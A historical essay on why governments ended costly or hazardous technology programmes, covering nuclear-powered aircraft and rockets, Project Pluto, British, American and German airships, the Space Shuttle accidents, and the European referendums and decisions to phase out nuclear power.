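On 1 December 1958, Aviation Week (1958) ran a more alarming report, headed "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". Papers Past's *Atom-Powered Bomber*, a wire report from the time, says the magazine credited the Soviet Union with a four-year lead and some American defence officials thought there was some truth in the story. Senator Dennis Chavez, who chaired the subcommittee on military spending, said Eisenhower could have all the money he wanted for an American version.

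The story was false. The aircraft was probably the M-50, a conventionally powered Soviet bomber. According to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*, Eisenhower told reporters on 10 December that there was "no reliable evidence of any kind" that the Soviets had flown a nuclear aircraft. In the same answer, according to a news script in the Marist Archives, he said that the United States could already build an atomic aircraft that flew a few hundred feet off the ground, but that it would be a useless stunt.

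The Pentagon took the same view. Time's *Slow Bird* reported that the Pentagon doubted the story and was prepared to endure the propaganda if the Soviets did fly first. An American nuclear bomber would have been no defence against a Soviet one, and the United States had other ways to deter an attack, so there was little reason to race except prestige. The race argument may still have helped the programme last until 1961, because cancelling it during the scare would have been awkward. But in November 1958 the Pentagon had rejected the Air Force's plan for flight tests, and it did not change that decision.

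The Soviet Union did have a programme, which American tests had encouraged. The CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea* cites a Russian account in which Soviet intelligence learned of a B-36 flight in December 1955 and took it as a step towards a nuclear-powered aircraft. From 1961 the Soviets flew their own bomber carrying a reactor that did not power it, but like the Americans, they never built a nuclear-powered aircraft.

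### Why Kennedy cancelled it

Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, halved the programme and provided for only one of the two engines, without specifying which. On 28 March Kennedy asked Congress to end work on both. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) he said that after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Materials and reactor research would continue under the AEC.

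Kennedy cited the money already spent as evidence of failure rather than as a reason to finish. General Electric disputed both of his claims, according to a newspaper report reproduced in The Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). Time's *Grounded by the Budget* described "howls of consternation" from manufacturers. More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the programme when it ended.

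The protests had little effect because Kennedy asked in the same message for more defence spending overall, and much of the increase was for weapons that could do the nuclear aircraft's job. That job had changed by 1958, when the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, asked for an aircraft that would stay in the air and launch missiles, so that a surprise attack could not destroy it on the ground.

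| What the nuclear aircraft was for | What could do it in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Striking distant targets from American bases | Long-range ballistic missiles, including Minuteman, whose production capacity Kennedy wanted to double |
| Surviving a surprise attack | Polaris submarines, which could hide underwater for long periods with their missiles; Kennedy asked for ten more |
| Keeping weapons in the air at all times | Conventional bombers, with funding to let one-eighth of the heavy bombers stay airborne |
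| Launching missiles from the air | Skybolt, a 1,000-mile missile under development for the B-52 bomber |
| Flying very long distances without landing | Aerial refuelling; three B-52s had flown round the world non-stop in 1957 |

Kennedy's government cancelled one of the substitutes, Skybolt, the following year. But the country did not need all of them, because the submarines alone gave it a force that was very hard to destroy. Nuclear power worked well in the submarines because they could carry a heavy shield.

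The substitutes also left the two companies that had designed the airframe, Lockheed and Convair, with less to lose than General Electric. Lockheed made the Polaris missile, and Convair belonged to General Dynamics, which built Polaris submarines.

Missiles also threatened to replace conventional bombers. In the same message, Kennedy reduced the B-70, a non-nuclear bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound, to a few prototypes. The objection was much the same as for the nuclear aircraft: the B-70 would cost far more than missiles and be easier to destroy.

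### Radiation in the records

Concern about radiation appears throughout the aircraft's records from 1948 onwards. In 1957 safety officials in Idaho burned a used fuel element over a pool of jet fuel to see what a crash might release. The element survived two hours of fire almost intact. When they melted another in a furnace, it released a radioactive cloud that the wind carried back over a nearby naval reactor site, at levels barely above the natural background.

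Later that year a Pentagon committee on hazards advised that nuclear-powered test flights in peacetime should stay over the ocean and take off from an island or the coast. In December 1958 the AEC refused to let the Air Force fly from Idaho or any other AEC site, reversing a 1952 decision. This wasted some design work and would have delayed a first flight, but the Pentagon responded by planning to find another base. As late as February 1960, York's office expected to develop one of the two engines and fly it in the mid-1960s.

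Neither Kennedy's message nor GAO's account of the termination mentions radiation. The passage in the budget message is too short to prove what Kennedy was thinking, but his speech two months later, on 25 May 1961, is better evidence. In it he proposed landing a man on the Moon and asked for an additional $23 million to speed up the Rover nuclear rocket. Kids Discover, an educational publisher, quotes him as hoping the rocket would reach "perhaps beyond the moon". A rocket reactor would run mostly in space, so the risks were different, but the request shows that Kennedy was willing to pay for flying reactors when he saw a use for them.

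The hazard still contributed indirectly. Protecting the crew from radiation required a heavy shield, and its weight was one of the main reasons the aircraft performed badly. As with germ weapons, which no commander could aim, the danger was part of what made the technology useless.

### Project Pluto

Leaving out the crew removed most of the need for a shield. Project Pluto, which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory developed for the Air Force, was to power a missile with a nuclear ramjet. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its own speed to force air in, so booster rockets would have had to get the missile moving first. It would then have flown thousands of miles at low altitude and about three times the speed of sound, carrying nuclear bombs.

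The reactor worked. Engineers ran a prototype in Nevada in 1961, and in May 1964 they ran a more powerful version at full power for about five minutes. The government cancelled the project that July, after spending about $260 million.

Flying the missile would have been much harder to justify than running its reactor on a test stand. The missile would have carried a lightly shielded reactor close to the ground and released some radioactive material in its exhaust. Its route to the Soviet Union could have taken it over allied countries. A test missile would also have needed somewhere to crash, and if its guidance failed, it might have come down in the wrong place, radioactive and at high speed.

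Ballistic missiles offered the same destruction without these problems. They reached their targets in about half an hour, while Pluto would have needed several hours, and no existing defence could stop them. Kennedy had applied this reasoning in March 1961 when he withdrew the Snark, a long-range missile with an ordinary jet engine, as obsolete. He cited progress in ballistic missiles, the Snark's unreliability and the difficulty of getting it past defences. Pluto would have been faster and harder to intercept than the Snark, but in 1964 it was still years from service, and hundreds of ballistic missiles were already in place.

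Radiation probably mattered more in this decision than in the one to cancel the aircraft, because it made even a test flight hard to arrange. But the Pentagon had funded the project for seven years knowing of this hazard, and the difference by 1964 was the larger number of ballistic missiles. The most vivid descriptions of the danger come from accounts written decades later, which can give the mistaken impression that horror ended the project. The danger has not deterred every government, as Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

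### Rover and NERVA

Rover began in 1955 at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. In 1960 the AEC and NASA set up a joint office to run it. Companies then developed the reactors into an engine called NERVA (Nuclear Engine for Rocket Vehicle Application).

A nuclear rocket engine pumps liquid hydrogen through a reactor, which heats it to more than 2,000 degrees Celsius without burning it, and the hot gas shoots out of a nozzle. Its exhaust is faster than a chemical rocket's because light molecules move faster than heavy ones at the same temperature. Exhaust speed rises roughly with the square root of temperature divided by molecular weight, and hydrogen has a molecular weight of 2. The best chemical rockets burn hydrogen with oxygen, so their exhaust is mostly water vapour, which has a molecular weight of 18. Their flame is hotter than a reactor can safely get, but not by enough to make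 up for the heavier molecules.

Engineers measure the result as specific impulse, which is the exhaust speed divided by the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface. It comes out in seconds, and a higher number means more push from each kilogram of propellant. A good hydrogen–oxygen engine reaches about 450 seconds, and NERVA's designers aimed for about 825. The rocket equation shows what this is worth:

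starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Suppose a spacecraft must have a mass of 100 tonnes after burning its propellant. To change its speed by 3 kilometres per second, roughly what it takes to leave Earth orbit for the Moon, a chemical engine needs about 97 tonnes of propellant and a nuclear one about 45. For a total change of 8 kilometres per second, which is closer to what a Mars expedition requires, the chemical engine needs about 513 tonnes and the nuclear one about 169. The nuclear engine therefore saves about 52 tonnes in the first case and 344 in the second. Its heavy reactor and large hydrogen tanks offset part of the saving, so it is much more valuable for Mars than for the Moon.

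In early tests, vibration broke fuel elements and pieces of them blew out of the nozzle, but later tests went well. In December 1967 a NERVA reactor ran at its full power of about 1,100 megawatts for an hour. The following year another Rover reactor briefly exceeded 4,000 megawatts. In 1969 an engine close to the flight design started 28 times. The remaining work by then was mostly engineering, though no nuclear rocket ever flew.

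By 1973 the government had spent about $1.4 billion on Rover and NERVA. The case for finishing the engine depended on a Mars expedition. A committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed one in 1969, possibly as early as the 1980s, but Nixon did not adopt the plan. NASA also stopped making the Saturn V, the rocket large enough to launch a NERVA stage. In 1972 Nixon committed the agency to the Space Shuttle, which used chemical engines. NERVA lost its funding at the beginning of 1973. Kids Discover dates the cancellation to late 1972 and attributes it to cost.

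The cost and the missing mission are one explanation, because $1.4 billion was not an extravagant price for an engine that could take people to Mars. Chemical rockets were a good substitute on every mission still planned, so the engine lost its additional value when the mission that needed it disappeared. It also lost one of its strongest supporters when Clinton Anderson retired in January 1973. Anderson, the New Mexico senator who turned against the supersonic airliner in 1971, had defended the nuclear rocket for years, partly because Los Alamos was in his state.

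Officials knew about the radiation risk. In January 1965 they deliberately destroyed a Rover reactor in the Nevada desert by making it run out of control, to learn how far the debris would spread, and the programme continued for another eight years. Its last reactor test, in 1972, was the first to clean the exhaust before releasing it. Stricter expectations about pollution would have made further testing more expensive. That is a modest effect, and it has not stopped the United States from starting new nuclear-rocket projects in recent years.

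## Fatal accidents: state airships and the Space Shuttle

Fatal accidents changed what governments were willing to pay for, but they did not immediately end the Space Shuttle or Britain's state airship programme. NASA lost two crews of seven in the Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that Nixon backed while the nuclear rocket NERVA went without a mission. It launched the Shuttle 110 more times after the first accident, in 1986, including 22 times after the second, in 2003. Britain's airship R101 crashed in October 1930, killing 48 people, including the minister in charge. In May 1931 the government decided to keep its other large airship, and it gave that one up only in August, during a budget crisis.

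### Two airships for the Empire

Aeroplanes in the 1920s had very unreliable engines and could fly 300 to 500 miles, only by day (Davison, 2015, *The R.101 story*). A rigid airship, which held separate bags of gas in a fabric-covered metal frame, could cross an ocean. It stayed up even if its engines stopped, and it needed a mooring mast instead of a runway.

In 1924 Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government began the Imperial Airship Scheme, which was to link Britain with India, Canada and eventually Australia. The Air Ministry would build the airship R101 at its works at Cardington, near Bedford. A subsidiary of the engineering firm Vickers would build the R100 in Yorkshire for a fixed price paid by the government. Between 1920 and March 1931 the government spent about £2.41 million on airships, nearly all of it on this scheme, according to a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1931).

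The government built two airships partly as insurance against losing one. Samuel Hoare, the air minister for most of the 1920s, told a conference of Empire leaders in 1926 that "a purely accidental failure of one ship should not terminate the whole programme." Sir John Simon, who chaired the inquiry into the R101's crash, reminded the House of Commons of this statement in May 1931, according to Hansard's *Statement by the Prime Minister*.

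Britain had already stopped and restarted its airship programme once. The government began closing it down in 1920, and research ended after another airship, the R38, broke up over Hull in 1921, killing 44 people. Three years later the government had to reassemble the staff it had let go.

### Too little lift

The R101 was as large as an ocean liner but could carry very little. In the 1931 debate, Simon explained the problem with a simple sum:

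useful lift = gross lift − fixed weight

The designers had hoped R101 would have a gross lift of 150 tons and a fixed weight of 90, leaving 60 tons for everything it carried. The finished ship had a gross lift of 148 tons and a fixed weight of 113, leaving only 35. The first leg to India, as far as Egypt, needed 25 tons of fuel, and the crew, stores and ballast came to about 18 tons. Even without passengers, this load of about 43 tons exceeded the 35 available.

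Engineers then cut the R101 in two and inserted an extra section with another gasbag. This raised the gross lift to about 161 tons and the weight to about 118, so the useful lift became 43 tons. That was just enough for the fuel, crew, stores and ballast, with almost no capacity left for paying passengers or cargo.

A bigger airship would have done better, because doubling every dimension multiplies the surface by four but the volume, and therefore the lift, by eight. In August 1930, before the crash, officials were planning two successors about 40% larger. But in May a minister had told Parliament that the government would take no decision on new airships until the R100 and R101 had made further experimental flights (Hansard, 1930). The programme's future therefore depended on those flights going well.

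### The pressure to fly

Lord Thomson, who had launched the scheme in 1924, returned as air minister in 1929. That autumn he promised that nobody would press the technical staff to attempt a long flight before the ship was ready, and said the policy was "safety first" and "safety second". In the summer of 1930 the R100 flew to Montreal and back. The R101 was due to fly to India in early October, while leaders from across the Empire were meeting in London to discuss airships and other matters. Thomson planned to get to India and back before the conference ended.

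Davison reports that Sir Sefton Brancker, the Director of Civil Aviation, unsuccessfully advised against flying to India without further tests and more mooring masts along the route. After it was lengthened, the R101 made only one trial flight, which lasted about 17 hours in calm weather. An oil cooler failed, so the crew never tried the altered ship at full speed. The captain received its certificate of airworthiness on the day he left.

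Blaming Thomson alone would be unfair. Hoare told the House of Commons that during his years in office almost every member had constantly demanded quick results, and MacDonald agreed that there had been "questions every day." Major Church, a member who knew the designers, said they had been "wildly keen" to go and had needed no pressure. They had spent six years on the ship and believed a flight to India would settle the future of airships in Britain.

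### The crash and the inquiry

The R101 left Cardington on the evening of 4 October 1930. Forecasters had expected winds of 20 to 30 knots over northern France, but Simon thought the ship met 50 knots or more. Shortly after two in the morning it struck the ground fairly slowly near Beauvais, and its hydrogen caught fire. Of the 54 people on board, 48 died, including Thomson, Brancker and most of the government's airship experts.

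According to The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931), the inquiry blamed a sudden loss of gas from one of the forward gasbags, combined with a strong downward air current. *The Lessons of R.101* (1931) notes that a slower leak had probably come first. Lawton's *Control, Response and Crash of HMA R.101* (2018) agrees that the forward gasbags failed, but argues that the ship was recovering from its first dive when the cable to its elevators (the flaps that raise or lower the nose) broke. The inquiry had assumed that the fire broke the cable afterwards. Nobody in the control car survived, so the disagreement may never be settled.

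Neither explanation meant that large airships were impossible. The inquiry left it to others to decide "whether the experiment should be further pursued", and Hoare read its report as finding nothing wrong with airships as such.

### Seven months after the crash

On 14 May 1931 MacDonald, who was again prime minister, gave the House three choices. Britain could go on building large airships, which he thought nobody wanted for the moment. It could scrap the R100 and pay about £20,000 a year to keep files on what other countries were doing, as his advisers on public spending recommended. Or it could repair the R100 and use it for experiments, at a cost of up to £140,000 a year. He chose the third, and the House supported him.

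His main argument was that airship riveters and crews took years to train, and that if Britain dismissed them and later changed its mind, it would have to pay to start again, as it had after the R38. Hoare added that scrapping the experiment after spending so much on it would not be true economy. That is partly the sunk-cost argument, but the experience of the 1920s gave it some support. Simon said it was not the British way to "give up a great adventure because of a calamity."

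If fear of another disaster was going to end the programme, it should have done so at this point. The deaths were recent, the inquiry had just reported, and the prime minister had lost a close friend, Thomson.

### The budget crisis

In August 1931 a financial crisis brought down the Labour government, and MacDonald formed a new one with the Conservatives and Liberals. On 11 September, according to Hansard (1931), he told the House that "very much to our regret" the government would dispose of the R100 and save £110,000 a year. It was seeking £70 million in savings, so the airship cut made up about one part in 600 of the total.

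The R100 had flown the Atlantic twice without serious structural trouble. It had cost £363,000, excluding flights and upkeep (Hansard, 1931). The government offered it to governments overseas, then sold it for scrap that autumn (Hansard, *Airship R100*). Preserving its frame would have cost only about £1,000 a year in direct charges, according to an estimate in Hansard (1931).

That last figure made some members doubt that money was the only reason. In a debate the following year, recorded in Hansard's *Airship development*, the member for Bedford suggested that somebody had wanted to remove a temptation from future governments. Sir Philip Sassoon, the junior air minister, replied that within two years the metal would have corroded too badly for long flights. He said the policy was "entirely due to the financial stringency", and that the government would have scrapped the R100 straight after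 the crash if the crash had been the reason.

Sassoon's point about timing is good, but it does not explain how small the programme had already become. Wellwood Johnston, who opened the debate, argued that neither the disaster nor the need for economy alone would have cut it so far. Employment figures at Cardington support his argument, falling from 860 when the R101 crashed to 380 by the following May and 71 by early 1932. Some of the first cut might have come anyway, since both ships were finished, but the crash seems to have ended most of the programme and the budget crisis the rest.

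The crash also led people to look harder at the economics. John Moore-Brabazon, a pioneer pilot who sat on the inquiry, was an airship enthusiast when it began. By 1932 he was asking whether airships would ever pay, and he said that for the next few years "the most important thing to keep in the air ..." He doubted that 100 passengers would board a ship full of hydrogen, and Britain could not get helium, which does not burn.

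Meanwhile, aeroplanes were improving as an alternative to airships. Imperial Airways, Britain's subsidised airline, had opened an aeroplane service to India in 1929, flying in short stages. Aeroplanes could not yet carry passengers across the Atlantic, as the airships' supporters kept pointing out. But the R101's route to India already had an air service, and the government could wait to see whether Germany or the United States made airships work across the Atlantic.

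### Akron and Macon

The United States Navy wanted airships to search the ocean for enemy fleets. It filled them with helium, so fire was not the main danger. In 1925 a storm tore apart its airship Shenandoah and killed 14 of the crew. The Navy later ordered two much larger ships, the Akron and the Macon, each able to launch and recover small aeroplanes in flight.

The Akron hit the sea in a storm off New Jersey on 4 April 1933. Only three of the 76 men on board survived, and the dead included Rear Admiral William Moffett, the Navy's head of aviation and the airships' most powerful supporter. The Navy put the Macon into service less than three months later. In February 1935 a gust off California broke the Macon's upper fin. The Navy had known that framework near the break was damaged but had not finished strengthening it. The ship came down slowly, the crew now had life jackets and rafts,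 and only two men died.

The Navy never built another rigid airship. It had continued after 73 deaths but stopped after two, so the shock of the accidents does not easily explain the decision. By 1935 it had no large airship left in service, and to continue it would have had to ask Congress for a new one without Moffett to make the case. A committee of engineers and scientists under William Durand reviewed the losses and recommended in 1936 that the country keep building airships, but the Navy did not follow its advice.

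The Navy had less need for rigid airships because aeroplanes could now do the scouting. The Catalina, a long-range flying boat, first flew in March 1935, a month after the Macon sank. The Navy could buy many Catalinas for the price of one airship, and if one was lost, the others could still scout. The Navy kept its blimps, smaller airships without a rigid frame, because they were useful for escorting convoys and hunting submarines. It flew them until the early 1960s.

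### The Hindenburg and the helium refusal

Germany had the best record with passenger airships. The Graf Zeppelin had flown since 1928 without killing a passenger, and ran a regular service to Brazil. The Nazi government helped pay for a larger ship, the Hindenburg, and from 1935 the government held a share, through the state airline, in the company that operated it. On 6 May 1937 the Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey. Thirty-five of the 97 people on board died, along with a man on the ground.

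Germany withdrew the Graf Zeppelin from service but kept building another airship, the Graf Zeppelin II. The builders adapted it for helium, which the Hindenburg's designers had also wanted. The United States was the only large producer of helium and had restricted exports since the 1920s. After the Hindenburg fire, Congress relaxed the law to allow sales for peaceful purposes, and the German company expected to buy what it needed. But after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, refused to approve the sale because he thought Germany might use the airship in a war. The law required his consent, and other officials could not persuade him.

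The Graf Zeppelin II flew on hydrogen from September 1938 but never carried paying passengers. Some of its flights were attempts to find out about British radar. Neither the fire nor Ickes's refusal to supply helium would have been enough alone to end German passenger service. Passengers would not have accepted hydrogen after the fire, but with helium Germany would probably have resumed its Atlantic service a year or so after the disaster.

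The airship service would soon have faced competition from aeroplanes. In May 1937 no airline carried passengers across the North Atlantic by aeroplane, although Pan American's flying boats had carried them across the Pacific since October 1936. Pan American began its Atlantic passenger service in June 1939. Its flying boats spent roughly a day in the air between New York and Lisbon, while the Hindenburg had usually taken two to three days between Lakehurst and Frankfurt. Pan American charged $375 one way, while the Hindenburg had charged $400 in 1936.

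Early in 1940, almost three years after the Hindenburg fire, the head of the German air force, Hermann Göring, ordered both Graf Zeppelins scrapped so that the metal could go into military aircraft. Aeroplanes had overtaken airships by then, but even without that competition, Germany could not have run an Atlantic passenger service during the war.

### What NASA promised for the Shuttle

NASA needed a new programme after the Moon landings. Employment on NASA work, including at contractors, fell from 394,000 in 1966 to 144,000 in 1971, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*. That history argues that the aerospace slump made it politically possible to support the Shuttle as a long-term national effort instead of one year at a time. NASA also had to show that a reusable spacecraft would save money, which required very frequent flights.

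| | Planned in the early 1970s | Achieved, 1981–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | About 50 | Nine at most; between four and five on average |
| Time from landing to next launch | About two weeks | About 50 days at best |
| Cost per flight | $10.5 million, or about $55 million in 2010 dollars | About $1.5 billion in 2010 dollars, including development |

The comparison in the last row is a little unfair because the planned figure left out development costs. But in its final years the Shuttle cost around $3 billion a year to operate and flew three to five times a year, so the operating cost per flight alone was at least ten times what NASA had planned.

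Most of the expense was for staff and facilities that NASA had to pay for whether or not it launched anything:

cost per flight = yearly fixed cost ÷ flights that year + extra cost of one flight

Suppose the Shuttle's fixed cost is $3 billion a year and each launch adds $100 million. Each flight then costs $160 million at 50 flights a year and $700 million at five. NASA could only make the Shuttle cheap by flying it often, which required treating an experimental vehicle as an airliner.

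### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against it, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA had found damaged seals after earlier flights but kept flying the Shuttle.

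A presidential commission blamed the seal and how NASA decided to launch. It also criticised NASA's push for 24 flights a year, which had strained crews, spare parts and staff. As at Cardington, the engineers were working to a timetable that the case for the programme depended on.

President Reagan decided in August 1986 to build a replacement, Endeavour, for nearly $2 billion. He also stopped the Shuttle from launching commercial satellites. The Air Force went back to ordinary rockets for most of its own satellites and gave up a Shuttle launch site in California on which it had spent billions. Flights resumed with redesigned boosters in September 1988, after a 32-month break.

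The government therefore abandoned some uses of the Shuttle and kept others. Launching satellites on it was easy to give up because ordinary rockets could do that without risking anyone's life. Flights to put people into orbit were just as dangerous, but the United States had no other way to do this, so it paid for repairs and a new spacecraft.

This division also weakened the economic case for the Shuttle. With fewer satellites to launch, it had even less chance of reaching the flight rate that was supposed to make it cheap. Yet the government kept flying it for another 25 years.

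### Columbia and the decision to retire

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Foam had struck Shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

The accident board's report, published in August 2003, blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam. The board thought NASA could fly the Shuttle again after making repairs and changing how it managed risk, and did not call for its immediate retirement. But it said the country should replace the Shuttle as soon as possible as its main way of carrying people to orbit, and that NASA should recertify the whole vehicle if it wanted to fly beyond 2010. Recertification would have meant retesting an ageing design down to its individual parts, at great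 expense.

In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would finish building the International Space Station and then retire in 2010. The money this freed would go towards a new spacecraft and a return to the Moon. Before the Columbia accident NASA had planned to fly the Shuttle until about 2020, so the accident probably shortened the Shuttle's life by about a decade.

The date depended on the one job that nothing else could do. The station's remaining large parts, including European and Japanese laboratories, were built to travel in the Shuttle's cargo bay. Completing it meant accepting a serious risk. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights. If the danger had stayed at that level, the chance of losing at least one more in the next 22 flights would have been

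1 − (111 ÷ 113)²² ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. NASA's repairs and inspections in orbit should have made the real risk lower, but foam came off again on the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, and the next flight was a year later. NASA had also cancelled a mission to repair the Hubble Space Telescope because its crew could not have sheltered at the station. It later reversed that decision, kept a second Shuttle ready as a rescue ship, and flew the mission in 2009.

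When the last Shuttle landed on 21 July 2011, its replacement was not ready. President Obama had cancelled the rocket meant to launch it, which was late and over budget, and NASA was paying private companies to develop alternatives. Americans could reach the International Space Station only by buying seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft until May 2020, when SpaceX first carried astronauts there. The price rose from about $21 million a seat in 2008 to more than $80 million a decade later, and the United States kept buying seats after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The United States had begun its space programmes largely to outdo the Soviet Union, but it was willing to depend on Russia for nearly nine years because the seats were available and the station kept working.

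### How accidents lead to an exit

The six accidents differ in how many people died, in what the sponsor did next, and in how soon it stopped.

| Accident | Deaths | Sponsor's first response | Time until the end of use | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, 1930 | 48 | Kept the R100 for research | About a year | Aeroplanes to India; ships across the Atlantic |
| Akron, 1933 | 73 | Put the Macon into service | 22 months | Surface ships and early flying boats |
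| Macon, 1935 | 2 | Built no replacement | None | Long-range flying boats |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | 36 | Finished another airship | Almost three years | Flying boats across the Atlantic, from 1939 |
| Challenger, 1986 | 7 | Repaired the design and built a replacement | 25 years | Ordinary rockets, but only for satellites |
| Columbia, 2003 | 7 | Repaired the design and flew 22 more times | Eight years | Russian spacecraft for crews; none for building the station |

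The number of deaths is a poor guide to how quickly a government stopped. Whether it had a substitute is a better guide, but not a perfect one, since Britain gave up the R100 although no aeroplane could replace it on the Atlantic. Britain could do so because it had never started a regular airship service, so nobody was relying on one.

Accidents seem to matter mainly because they force a decision. A programme normally continues unless somebody stops it, but after a crash somebody has to approve the repairs, find money for a new ship and sign the order to fly again. The separate vote on the American supersonic airliner had a similar effect, since the airliner's funding would run out unless both houses of Congress acted. When a sponsor has to justify new spending, weaknesses it has tolerated for years, such as the R101's poor lift or the Shuttle's cost, count against the programme.

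The airship crashes also killed the people who would have argued for continuing. Thomson and Moffett had protected their programmes from sceptics in their own governments, and the R101 crash killed most of Britain's airship designers. The Shuttle accidents left NASA's leadership, its contractors and their supporters in Congress in place, which may partly explain why the Shuttle recovered twice.

These cases all come from programmes that eventually ended, so they may exaggerate the effect of accidents. Soyuz accidents killed one cosmonaut in 1967 and three in 1971, but the Soviet Union redesigned the spacecraft each time and kept flying it, and Soyuz carried American astronauts after the Shuttle retired. Almost everyone who died in these airships and spacecraft had chosen to be on board, whereas a nuclear power plant accident can threaten a whole region of people who made no such choice and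 who can vote.

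## Votes and party politics: retreats from civilian nuclear power

Austria, Sweden, Italy and Germany decided to give up nuclear power between 1978 and 2011. Austria's only plant had never run, but the other three countries had working reactors, and Germany's were very profitable. Nuclear power is the strongest case for the hazard explanation because, after years of protest about accidents and radioactive waste, governments gave up plants they had already paid for.

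### How the four states promoted nuclear power

In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered American reactors, fuel and training to other countries. European governments were enthusiastic, but electricity companies were often less keen. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof 2020), a set of national histories, reports that many companies joined only after states had taken on the financial risk. West Germany's utilities had plenty of coal and thought reactors would cost too much. They held back until public money had paid for research centres and trained the experts.

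In Austria the state controlled the electricity industry. When the government ordered a reactor in 1971, it chose a German and Austrian consortium to give Austrian firms experience, even though it thought a Swedish company had made the best offer. Italy used a World Bank loan to build a plant in its poorer south, and nationalised its electricity industry in 1962. Sweden paid for research that it hoped would lead to both electricity and nuclear weapons.

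### Austria: a finished plant that never ran

The Austrian reactor stood at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The first people to object were local doctors, who warned of radiation damage in 1969, and a public health league with roots in the eugenics movement. Maoist students joined in from 1975. The government tried to calm the argument in 1976 with public debates in ten cities, but these mostly helped opponents find each other and form a national organisation.

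Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for starting the Zwentendorf reactor. The People's Party replied that it supported nuclear power but considered the plant unsafe. Kreisky then called a referendum and promised to resign if he lost. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted against starting the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes.

The result had other causes besides fear of the reactor. Kirchhof's volume suggests that some conservatives who liked nuclear power voted no to get rid of Kreisky. His own supporters also stayed at home. Turnout was 64.1%, compared with more than 90% at parliamentary elections in those years. Either could account for the 30,000-vote margin. Opposition was strongest in Vorarlberg, in the far west, where 84.4% voted no. People there had already marched against a planned reactor across the Swiss border.

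Kreisky did not resign. A month later parliament unanimously banned nuclear power and required a two-thirds majority and another referendum to lift the ban. An attempt to lift it failed in 1985, so Austria had settled the question before the Chernobyl disaster. The plant had cost 14 billion schillings, about $1 billion at the time, and became a store of spare parts for similar German reactors. Austria's decision showed that the nuclear executive who wanted to build plants before opponents noticed was wrong to assume that no government would waste so much concrete and steel.

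### Sweden: a vote to leave slowly

Sweden's Social Democrats lost power in 1976 after 44 years, partly because of their support for nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they agreed to a referendum, which kept the issue out of that year's election.

On 23 March 1980 Swedish voters chose between three ways of phasing out nuclear power, with no option to keep it permanently. Options 1 and 2 would both have ended it in the distant future and differed mainly over public ownership. Together they won 58% of the vote. Option 3, which grassroots campaigners had proposed, would have ended it much sooner and won 38.7%. The remaining 3.3% of ballots were blank.

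The referendum was only advisory. Parliament set 2010 as the target for closing the last reactor, but it also let the industry finish the reactors already planned, so the number in operation rose from six in 1980 to twelve in 1985. Chernobyl did not change this policy, because the government worried about jobs and the price of electricity. The first closures came from a deal in 1997 between the Social Democrats, the Left Party and the Centre Party. The government closed the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005, after years of Danish complaints. Ten reactors were still running in 2010, when parliament allowed companies to replace them.

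### Italy: an accident abroad and three narrow questions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Italian campaigners collected enough signatures for a referendum, which took place on 8 and 9 November 1987.

Italy's referendum asked three questions about nuclear power. About 81% voted to end the government's power to impose a site on an unwilling town, about 80% to end payments to towns that accepted plants, and 72% to stop the state electricity company from taking part in nuclear projects abroad. No question asked whether Italy should close its reactors, but politicians treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power in general. The government stopped work on a nearly finished station at Montalto di Castro and had closed all the remaining reactors by 1990.

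### Germany: out, back in and out again

Germany's anti-nuclear movement became nationally important in February 1975, when winegrowers and other local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. The reactor was never built. In 1979 about 100,000 people demonstrated against a nuclear waste site at Gorleben. Activists founded the Green party the following year, and in 1998 it entered the federal government as the junior partner of the Social Democrats.

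The new government negotiated an exit with the electricity companies and put it into law in 2002. Each reactor could generate a fixed amount of additional electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and then had to close. Companies could move these allowances between reactors, usually from an old one to a newer one. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2023) reports that the last plant was due to close in 2022.

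In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the operating lives of seven reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. About 250,000 Germans joined protests (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, 2020). On 27 March Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the remaining nine by the end of 2022.

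Fukushima contributed less to Germany's exit from nuclear power than people often suppose. The Isar 2 reactor in Bavaria was due to close in about 2020 under the original plan and in 2034 under the extension, and it closed in 2023. The 2011 decision shut the older reactors abruptly, but for the newer ones it mostly restored a timetable that Merkel had abandoned months earlier.

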